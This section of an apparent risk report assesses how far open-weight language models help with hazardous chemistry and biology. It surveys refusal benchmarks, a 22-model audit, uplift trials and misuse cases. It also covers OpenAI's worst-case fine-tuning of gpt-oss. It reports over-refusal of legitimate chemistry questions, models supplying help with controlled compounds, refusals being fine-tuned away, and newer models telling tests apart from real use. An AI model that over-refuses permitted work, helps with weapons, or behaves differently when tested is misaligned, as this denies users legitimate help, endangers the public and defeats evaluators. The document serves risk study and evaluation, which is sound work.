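Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test, so no single percentage can describe how willing a model is to help with hazardous chemistry. One large open model refused 3.3% of the SciKnowEval questions and 47.6% of the SOSBench prompts. All but one of the models, open and closed, refused a larger share of the SOSBench prompts. This is odd if the SciKnowEval questions are as plainly dangerous as the laboratory says. Many of them may read like ordinary chemistry, which could explain the difference.

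The laboratory's chemical safety score combines a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer, which hides the difference between them. The score is the average of five figures: the share of questions a model gets wrong on each of three knowledge tests, and the share it refuses on each of two refusal tests. A score below 51.3% triggers an early warning. The small model that refused most often scores about 68%, well above that threshold. If someone trained away its refusals, its score would fall to about 33%, although its knowledge would not have changed. The average may be a fair summary for a closed model, since the developer can keep the refusals in place, but only the knowledge scores will still hold for an open-weight model once someone has removed its refusals.

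*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compares nine developers and lists WMDP as a diagnostic separate from its tests of models' willingness to help. One of those tests uses HarmBench, a set of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. A model fails if it explains how to do the task, even if it adds a warning. Six developers scored between 85.7 and 97.2 out of 100, and the other three scored 59.4, 50.5 and 18.8. Both groups include developers of open-weight models, so publishing the weights doesn't mean a company skipped refusal training.

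Reflection AI more recently tested 13 open models on biology, using 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones. Ten of the models refused at most 35.9% of the dangerous requests, and the other three refused between 61.3% and 77.1%. Any substantive answer counted as a failure to refuse, even if it was incomplete or incorrect. All 13 models answered at least 97% of the harmless requests. The models may respond differently to chemistry requests.

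### The 22-model audit

The most detailed evidence on models' willingness to answer chemistry questions comes from Shao and colleagues. In June 2026 they put the same questions to 22 open-weight and closed models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The questions covered 100 compounds from lists of controlled drugs, toxic chemicals and other risky substances and, for comparison, 200 compounds that had shown no activity in any toxicity test researchers had run on them.

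The team asked each model separate questions about what a compound was, what it did and how to synthesise, prepare or obtain it. The figures here exclude a fourth question, about related compounds. The team labelled the answers by hand. They counted substantive partial help as operational help, and they counted an answer that refused but still gave useful information as both help and refusal.

| Type of answer | Risk-group compounds | Reference compounds |
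|---|---|---|
| Gave substantive operational help | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Explicitly refused operational help | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Described what the compound does | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Mentioned its legal status when identifying it | 64.9% | 5.5% |

Models helped with the reference compounds in 90.5% of cases, which is mostly good because chemists and students often need such help. They helped with the risk-group compounds in about three of every four cases, a fairly small drop.

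The models often recognised that a compound was controlled, but this made little difference to whether they helped. They gave operational help 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned the compound's legal status in a separate conversation, and 77.8% of the time when they hadn't. The gap of 4.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points less help to 8 points more. A model may be able to identify a compound as controlled but not apply that information when asked a different question.

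Models varied widely around the average, helping with anywhere from 10 to all 100 of the risk-group compounds. Fifteen models helped with at least 80, three with 51 to 59, and four with 34 or fewer. The fifteen included both open-weight and closed models.

A model can have a low rate of help with dangerous compounds partly because it refuses many legitimate requests too. One model helped with 10 of the 100 risk-group compounds and 187 of the 200 reference compounds, so it separated the two groups well. Another helped with 29 of the risk-group compounds but only 88 of the reference compounds, and refused outright for 108 of them. Much of the second model's caution was over-refusal, meaning that it turned down legitimate requests because they resembled harmful ones.

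Structural resemblance to a risky compound did not make models more likely to refuse. Half of the 200 reference compounds were fairly similar in structure to compounds in the risk collection, and half were quite different. Models helped with the similar ones 91.7% of the time and with the others 89.3% of the time, and they refused the similar ones slightly less often.

### What the audit's figures mean

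The 74.8% figure does not measure how often models help with chemical weapons. Shao and colleagues drew on a collection of 3,344 compounds, of which 2,961, or 88.5%, were medicines and new psychoactive substances (recently invented recreational drugs). Only 31 came from records labelled as schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The paper doesn't break down the 100 compounds in the audit, but if they resemble the full collection, most were drugs of some kind. A model's willingness to discuss drugs may be a poor guide to how it answers questions about nerve agents.

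The HarmBench results support this reading. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, helped with 82 of the 100 risk-group compounds, but Z.ai scored 95.3 out of 100 on the direct requests for chemical or biological harm. Anthropic's three closed models helped with 94 to 100 of the compounds, but Anthropic scored 94.4 on the direct requests. The comparison is loose because the dashboard may have tested different versions of the models, and developers can train their models on a public test like HarmBench. Still, it suggests that these companies' models respond very differently to a direct request for harm than to a technical question about a controlled compound.

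The operational figure also combines help with making, preparing and obtaining a compound. Helping someone obtain a medicine could mean only explaining that it needs a prescription, which is much less serious than helping someone make an illegal drug, but the published rates don't separate the two. The rates show more clearly that models differ widely in which requests they answer than how much harm the answers could do.

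The audit's results also depend on how it was run. It reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosts may add filters that someone running the weights at home would not have. Each question was a single message with no follow-up. The audit concentrated on the kind of model that companies offer online, so its rates may not hold for the much smaller models in most survival assistants.

The labels record whether a model complied with a request, not whether its instructions would have worked. A small model's chemistry instructions could be wrong for the same reasons its first-aid advice is unreliable, and a beginner would struggle to spot the mistakes. These errors are not a reliable safeguard, though, because a failed attempt with toxic or explosive materials can injure the person who tries it and anyone nearby.

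*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the latest version of Switzerland's public open-weight model, examines what such answers would give a moderately skilled attacker trying to make an indiscriminate weapon at home. It leaves out biological and nuclear weapons, which need specialised equipment or materials that are hard to get. Altered versions of the model produced realistic-looking instructions in the cases the developers examined. No answer contained enough information on its own to make a weapon at home, and the developers found nothing in the answers that wasn't already on the web. The developers were testing their own medium-sized model, and a more capable one might give more useful instructions.

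## Does a model add anything to what a search engine or a book provides?

People without scientific training write better laboratory plans with a model than with the internet alone. But in the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work, few people completed the work, and those with models did so at about the same rate as those without. Both results come from biology. No one has published a controlled trial in chemistry, so any estimate of what a downloadable model adds in chemistry must rely on graded answers, expert argument and a few criminal cases.

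### Uplift and the odds ratio

Uplift is a person's chance of succeeding with a model minus their chance with the sources they would otherwise use, such as a search engine, a textbook or a library. If the chance is 15% with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points. A model that only repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. When a developer is deciding whether to publish another open-weight model, those other sources include the open models people already have, and researchers call the added risk marginal risk.

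Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a difference. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance means odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. If *p* is the chance without the model and *R* is the odds ratio, the chance with the model is *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

AISI compared non-experts who used leading models with a group who had only the internet, and found an odds ratio of 4.7 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The task was to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions) for virus recovery, the laboratory work of producing live virus from genetic material. AISI scores such protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component, and it has checked a selection of them in a laboratory.

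Someone with a 10% chance using the internet alone has odds of 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 0.52, which is a chance of about 34% (0.52 divided by 1.52). The table repeats the calculation for other starting chances.

| Chance with the internet alone | Chance with a model | Range, using the interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% | 7 points |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 24 points |
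| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 32 points |

These starting chances are illustrative, because AISI published the ratio without either group's success rate. A ratio of 4.7 can mean a modest change or a very large one, so it is hard to interpret until someone measures the starting chance.

An odds ratio of 4.7 also doesn't make success 4.7 times as likely. A rise from 10% to 34% makes it 3.4 times as likely. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes novices with models as 4.16 times "more accurate" on computer-based biology tests, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The study also measured the starting chance, which was low. On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with a model.

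### From a written protocol to a finished product

Even when a protocol is feasible, someone still has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this practical step with 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The team randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus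 that gene-therapy researchers use.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

If AISI's odds ratio had applied in the laboratory, it would have raised a starting success rate of 6.6% to about 25%, or 19 of the 77 people with models. Only four succeeded. The comparison is rough because the tasks, people and models differed, but forecasters had expected a similar result, with a median forecast that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

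The trial doesn't rule out a benefit. There were only nine completions in total, so the confidence interval for the model group's success rate is wide, running from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

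These results are surprising given how well models do in written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The participants could not reliably get that expertise from the models. On the DNA task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have.

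AISI is more positive about its own laboratory studies. It reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. However, it gives no success rate for people without a model, and the heaviest users may have succeeded because they were the most persistent. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

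The models in the trial are now well over a year old. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the best downloadable models matched them between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The trial may therefore be a fair guide to what a novice could have done then with a large open-weight model and no safeguards. The newest models could probably add more than the trial found, while a survival assistant small enough to run on a phone would probably add less.

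### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence comes from grading what models write. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark grades model responses about terrorism, including chemical weapons and explosives. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, released the first results in July 2026 in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
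| Models tested | 27 (23 open-weight, 4 closed) |
| Answers graded | Nearly 2,500 |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Answers that opened with a refusal or warning, then supplied the content | 15% |
| Answers judged to give usable uplift | About a third |
| Models with at least one CBRNE answer that went beyond a web search | 15 of 27 |

About 43% of the answers were not full refusals. Assuming no full refusal counted as uplift, the graders found something usable in roughly three-quarters of that 43%. They also judged that nine of the 15 models in the last row gave accurate answers that someone could act on.

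The sample included two open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove their refusals. These complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raises the average compliance rate. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of them. Among those 25, neither open-weight nor closed models were consistently safer.

Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. The second figure is much worse than most developers achieved on HarmBench's direct requests for chemical or biological harm. But the samples are small. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so an even split would give each kind about 95 answers, or three or four per model. A few oddly worded questions could change the figure for one subject considerably. The stated purpose of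 a request also affected how often models complied, even when its technical content stayed the same.

The best feature of the grading is its baseline. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person might find in a comparable time. The graders then judged how much the model's answer added to those results. Many safety tests lack this comparison and count any detailed answer as dangerous.

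A software agent's search is an imperfect substitute for a person's. If the agent missed a relevant page, the model would look more useful than it was. The agent would also miss a printed book that a determined person could borrow. Graders judged whether a text was "usable", but nobody tested whether a novice could follow it.

The count of 15 models needs careful interpretation because a single answer that beats the search is enough for a model to be counted. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the 27 models answered 20 CBRNE questions, and each answer had a 4% chance of beating the search. Each model would have a 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, chance of giving at least one such answer, so about 15 models would be counted on average. A 4% rate of grading mistakes would produce the same result. The share of CBRNE answers that beat the search would therefore be more informative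 than the number of models.

Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, since a real user can ask again. That is a reasonable description of how readily models help, but less so of the harm they could cause, because an answer that a grader rates highly may still fail in use. The tests also leave out the back-and-forth in which a model corrects a user's mistakes, which may be where it adds most beyond what a search engine provides.

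### "It's already on the internet"

Much of the information that worries people is public, and attackers often have little need for anything more advanced. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian note that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Terrorist groups tend to prefer methods they know will work. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad organisation, which better information does not fix.

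For the most dangerous chemicals, materials may be a greater obstacle than knowledge. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, knows of no publicly documented amateur attempt to make a nerve agent. He attributes this to the scarcity and close monitoring of the precursors rather than to a lack of chemical knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had many scientists and engineers. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites UN and EU work that lists specialised expertise, controlled substances and suitable facilities as the main hurdles for such groups; of these, a chatbot mainly affects expertise.

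The older sources are also more reliable, since an editor and several reviewers have usually checked a chemistry textbook, while nobody has checked a model's answer.

People who think models add something mostly argue that models help users apply information they could find elsewhere, and rarely claim that models reveal secrets. A search returns dozens of pages that contradict each other, are written for readers with different levels of training and leave out what their writers considered obvious. A model can select the relevant part, explain it in simpler words and suggest why an attempt failed. On AISI's troubleshooting questions in chemistry and biology, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who averaged 38% on the chemistry questions.

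Convenience may also affect how many people attempt an attack. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that easier access to public information makes it more likely that someone will use it. He adds that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks. A trial that gives everyone the same task cannot detect whether more people would attempt it.

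OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that tools for legitimate research could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The report, written by an advisory group to OPCW, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, also expects automated laboratories to reduce the need for hands-on expertise. Such laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research settings, so they offer little to someone working at home with a downloaded model.

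Arithmetic helps explain why the two camps misunderstand each other. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a person has an even chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 60%, the total becomes 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a small gain at each step more than doubles the chance of success.

Now suppose that one of the five steps is obtaining a controlled material, which has a 2% chance of success with or without the model. The chance of completing all five steps rises from about 0.13% to 0.26% with the model. That is still a doubling, but an increase of only about a tenth of a percentage point, so two people could judge the same plan differently depending on whether they focus on the relative increase or the small total.

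Even a tiny uplift matters if enough people attempt an attack or the harm is great enough. Although Jogalekar emphasizes precursors, he thinks AI makes chemical attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable". CSIS expects low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, which it still considers dangerous, but it does not expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

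Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, such as recognising at a glance that an experiment has started to fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people in biology. Its ten-person pilot was too small to show whether a model helps them overcome that barrier.

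In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They examine an extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses, and identify the elements of success that a model could describe in words. They also report conversations in which three models from 2024, one of them the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance on a virology task.

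The historical case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult chemistry without a laboratory career, but not how often, because people who tried and gave up leave fewer records. It also weakens part of the argument about AI, because the attacker succeeded years before chatbots existed. If written sources were enough for him, a model would have added less.

The conversations have a different weakness. Accurate guidance given to a specialist doesn't establish that a beginner could finish the work, because specialists can ask the right follow-up question and recognise a bad answer, and a beginner may be able to do neither. Hong and colleagues tested beginners with newer models, and about 95% did not complete the core tasks.

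That trial doesn't confirm the old view of tacit knowledge either. Growing cells takes a steady hand and careful sterile technique, yet it was the task where models seemed to help most. People struggled more with the DNA task, partly because the models gave them incorrect information, a failure of written knowledge that a more accurate model could fix. The participants also had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might take years.

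Brent and McKelvey are therefore probably right that evaluators should not treat hands-on skill as a fixed barrier. But their evidence cannot establish their stronger conclusion, that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The argument is even harder to assess for chemistry, because it rests on one successful attacker and no comparison with people who failed.

### Questions asked and harm done

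Records of real misuse are less artificial than tests, but they range from worrying questions to completed attacks. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users, and Pearl mentions no resulting injuries.

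That is good evidence that some people ask and that models sometimes answer correctly. It doesn't show how many meant to act, and some may have been curious or testing the system. A headline can also make a test look like a real plot. In November, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained such help from four leading chatbots, though no real attack was under way.

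Police in Pakistan arrested a 17-year-old in September 2026 on suspicion of seeking advice from Claude and other chatbots about poisoning his father, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance*. Investigators allege that he made one attempt, which failed, and then asked for more information. The investigation was still open, and nothing reported so far shows whether the chatbots told him anything he could not have found with a search.

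In the Pakistani case, the FBI passed on the email address and internet addresses linked to the suspect's account, and investigators used them to trace him. If he had run a downloaded model offline, he would have had no such account. Police might still have found the conversations on his computer, but they would first have needed another reason to seize it.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism's wider tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant, across at least 11 tools, and links them to more than 70 deaths.

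The models linked to those deaths did not necessarily cause them. An attacker may have used a chatbot for a small part of a plan, or for something a search would have supplied. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon. Even if that is true, it would be hard to say how much he learned from each, or whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot. American law enforcement described a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. That is stronger evidence of practical use, but nobody can observe what the bomber would have done without ChatGPT.

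Established groups also use chatbots. ICCT cites Cambridge University research in which Boko Haram militants in Nigeria described using chatbots to improve weapons and tactics. Interviews are better evidence that militants use chatbots than that chatbots make them more capable. In one reported example, fighters asked for advice on adapting motorcycles for jumps and later used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl points out that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

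The cases show that people planning violence use AI and sometimes go on to hurt others, but not how many attacks succeeded because of it. Most of the well-documented cases involve online services or conventional weapons, and the failed poisoning in Pakistan is the closest to hazardous chemistry. The shortage of offline cases is only slightly reassuring, because an offline model's developer has no records of its use to hand over.

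### The missing chemistry trial

As of early December 2026, no public controlled study has measured how much a language model helps people with hazardous chemistry, or with a harmless substitute task. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article on chemical-weapons monitoring, argues that evaluators have concentrated on biology and assumed that chemistry is similar enough. Existing chemistry tests measure whether a model recalls, reasons about or refuses to discuss dangerous material, but they don't compare people who have the model with people who don't.

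Such comparisons are possible. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which AISI had 157 people attempt computer-security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A chemistry trial would need a laboratory and strict supervision, as the biology trial did, but participants could work on harmless substances.

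Biology results can't simply fill the gap, because the precursors, equipment, supply chains and mistakes that stop people are different. Uplift may also vary widely within chemistry. It is probably small where a label or an ordinary reference book already contains everything relevant, or where controls on materials would stop almost anyone. It could be larger where the materials are obtainable and a person's main difficulty is understanding or correcting a procedure. Nobody has published measurements that would show how large this last group is.

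Even a novice's chance of success without a model is unknown. A useful study would report how often novices complete a harmless chemical procedure using books and the internet, with and without a model. It would also record injuries and dangerous mistakes. To apply to survival assistants, it would have to include models small enough to run on a phone or a cheap computer, which neither AISI's protocol study nor the trial by Hong and colleagues did.

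## How do developers test a model before publishing its weights?

No one can recall published weights, so a developer has to find out before release what malicious users could do with the model, including after others have modified it. The best-documented attempt is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. OpenAI modified the larger model to make it as capable as possible in dangerous subjects, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for serious biological and chemical risk. But every capability test it published for that risk category was about biology.

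### Why test an altered model?

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about the stages of a biological attack, on which human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI also tested a copy it had altered to stop refusing and to do well in biology, and that copy scored higher than the experts. Someone who saw only the 0% score might have thought the model contained nothing useful to an attacker.

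*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper on these tests, calls the method malicious fine-tuning, though a more neutral name is a worst-case fine-tuning test. The paper points out that reports on earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate helps predict what an ordinary user will see, but an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model to refuse less.

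Few users could alter a large model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Z.ai and the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI, describes four groups of potential attackers, from ordinary users who leave the weights alone to well-resourced actors with skills and computers comparable to a developer's. But one capable group can publish its altered copy for everyone else to download, as happened with the two altered models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It therefore makes sense for a developer to assume that an attacker will be skilled and well funded.

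Tse and colleagues also argue that open-weight models need a lower danger threshold than closed ones. A developer can judge a closed model as it will run, with filters and monitoring in place, but has to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous capability anyone could get out of it. They cite research showing that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, refusal scores are most misleading for the largest models. They call worst-case testing necessary before any open-weight release.

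Testing one model by itself can miss some of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that are harder to find by testing those models from outside.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would release its first open-weight models since GPT-2, then postponed them indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. It released two models on 5 August. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, so many home users can run it. OpenAI ran the worst-case tests on the larger model because it was more capable.

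Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. Anyone who could would have much less need of gpt-oss. METR, which reviewed the method, noted that these assumptions exclude a biology start-up with more resources, which might retrain the model heavily for honest reasons and then publish the result.

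OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold called "High" for each kind of severe risk it tracks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful" uplift that lets them create known biological threats. Less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat the closed ChatGPT agent as High in the biological and chemical category, which activated extra safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Many safeguards of that kind would not be available for an open-weight model.

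OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with four main models. One was a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, which represented what an attacker might extract from a closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. The other three were the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

### What the tests found

The table combines the paper's results with the human scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). "Worst-case version" means the copy altered to do as well as possible in biology.

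| Biology test | Human comparison | Worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of an attack | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that usually comes from experience | Strong individual expert: 63%; experts' consensus answers: 80% | Between the two human scores, one point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
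| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | Median expert: 42%; consensus: 54% | Below both human scores and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (52 procedures) | Strong individual expert: 36.4% | Below the expert and o3, above the open models |
| Solving practical problems in virology | Average expert: 40% | Above the experts, below o3 |

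The worst-case version scored below o3 on every test except the second, where it led by one point. That lead may not be real, because o3 also comes first on that test in the model card, which used the final release version rather than a near-final one. The altered model answered written questions well but missed many errors in laboratory procedures. A novice would need to spot such errors whenever an experiment went wrong.

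SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the worst-case version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. After giving it design tasks and probing it by hand, SecureBio judged it less reliable and thorough than o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with the worst-case version in biology, so its lead over open models had largely disappeared by the time gpt-oss was published.

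The altered model also scored below o3 in hacking, and no model broke into any of the simulated networks without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either category.

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it didn't alter the competitors in the same way, and in its own biology tests they had no web access while gpt-oss did. Equal treatment would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead. A narrower lead supports the decision to release gpt-oss, but it is less reassuring about open models in general, because the study didn't measure how dangerous the competitors could become.

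Such a test also cannot establish the true "worst case". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better tools or further training on the filtered-out material might have increased the model's measured capabilities. Most of their tests were harmless proxies, and no novices took part, although the High threshold is defined by what novices could do. The judgement that gpt-oss was below High is therefore an inference from test scores, and in the eight-week laboratory trial people with models did much worse than written tests would have predicted. That error would overstate the model's danger, while the shortcomings that Wallace and colleagues list would understate it.

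Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. A copy with its refusals removed would probably score lower on a disconnected laptop because it couldn't browse. But an attacker who can run the model offline may still choose to connect it to the web.

These tests are also 16 months old. Tse and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become harder because the newest models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They recommend repeating the affected tests whenever a developer changes the training data, the post-training, the model's tools or how it will be released.

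### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its method before publication. They saw an early draft of the paper and private details of the tests, and they could question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as fully implemented. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent, and it counts five of those as implemented and one as partly addressed. The partly addressed one probably explains why OpenAI's total is higher.

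Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures. METR thought a model's rating might depend on it because it was the only one of four biology tests on which the closed model o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. An earlier version had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have memorised from the web. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

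OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It first replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement based on test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", meaning limits it had set before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

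This is a serious omission. If o3 beat the experts on three of four tests and still rated below High, outsiders cannot tell whether passing the fourth would have changed its rating. They also cannot confirm that OpenAI kept the same threshold after seeing the results. Nothing suggests that OpenAI moved it, but public thresholds would remove the doubt. When a company has to update its thresholds for new tests, METR suggests that it share them with the public or outside reviewers before running those tests.

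METR's role was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The review makes the testing method more credible, but METR did not certify the model as safe.

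### Marginal risk and repeated small steps

OpenAI asked both whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms and whether it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The company decided that the model would not significantly advance those capabilities, because on most tests an existing open model scored at or near the same level. This argument from marginal risk holds that if an attacker can already download an equally useful model, publishing another adds little danger, while withholding it would deprive researchers, doctors and everyone else of its benefits.

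The main objection is that small additions can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best existing open model scores 50 on some test of dangerous capability, and that every developer may publish a model whose worst-case version scores up to 3 points above the best existing open model.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
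| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

All five releases obey the rule, yet together they add 15 points. In general, *n* releases with an allowed step of *d* points can add *n* × *d* points, and the rule itself never calls a halt. A second rule that limited the total gain to 10 points would block the fourth release. (A gain of 15 points on a test is not the same as a gain of 15 points in anyone's chance of carrying out an attack, which could rise by much more or much less.)

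The five releases could come from five companies, each truthfully reporting that its own model made little difference. Measurement error adds to the problem: Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so a developer might be unable to distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain. The 15-point total would be much easier to detect, but only if someone compared the fifth model with the starting point. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection too, and recommend that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

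A company's choice of baseline affects whether its threshold becomes harder to reach over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares several companies' policies, reports that Meta measures uplift against "textbooks, internet, existing AI". If "existing AI" includes last year's open models, every release raises the baseline, and later models must be more capable to reach the same threshold. Comparing each model with the tools available in one fixed year would avoid this.

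Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. However, their scheme also relies partly on relative comparisons, since they want the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and only light checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, a given level of capability will qualify for lighter checks, even though it remains just as useful to an attacker.

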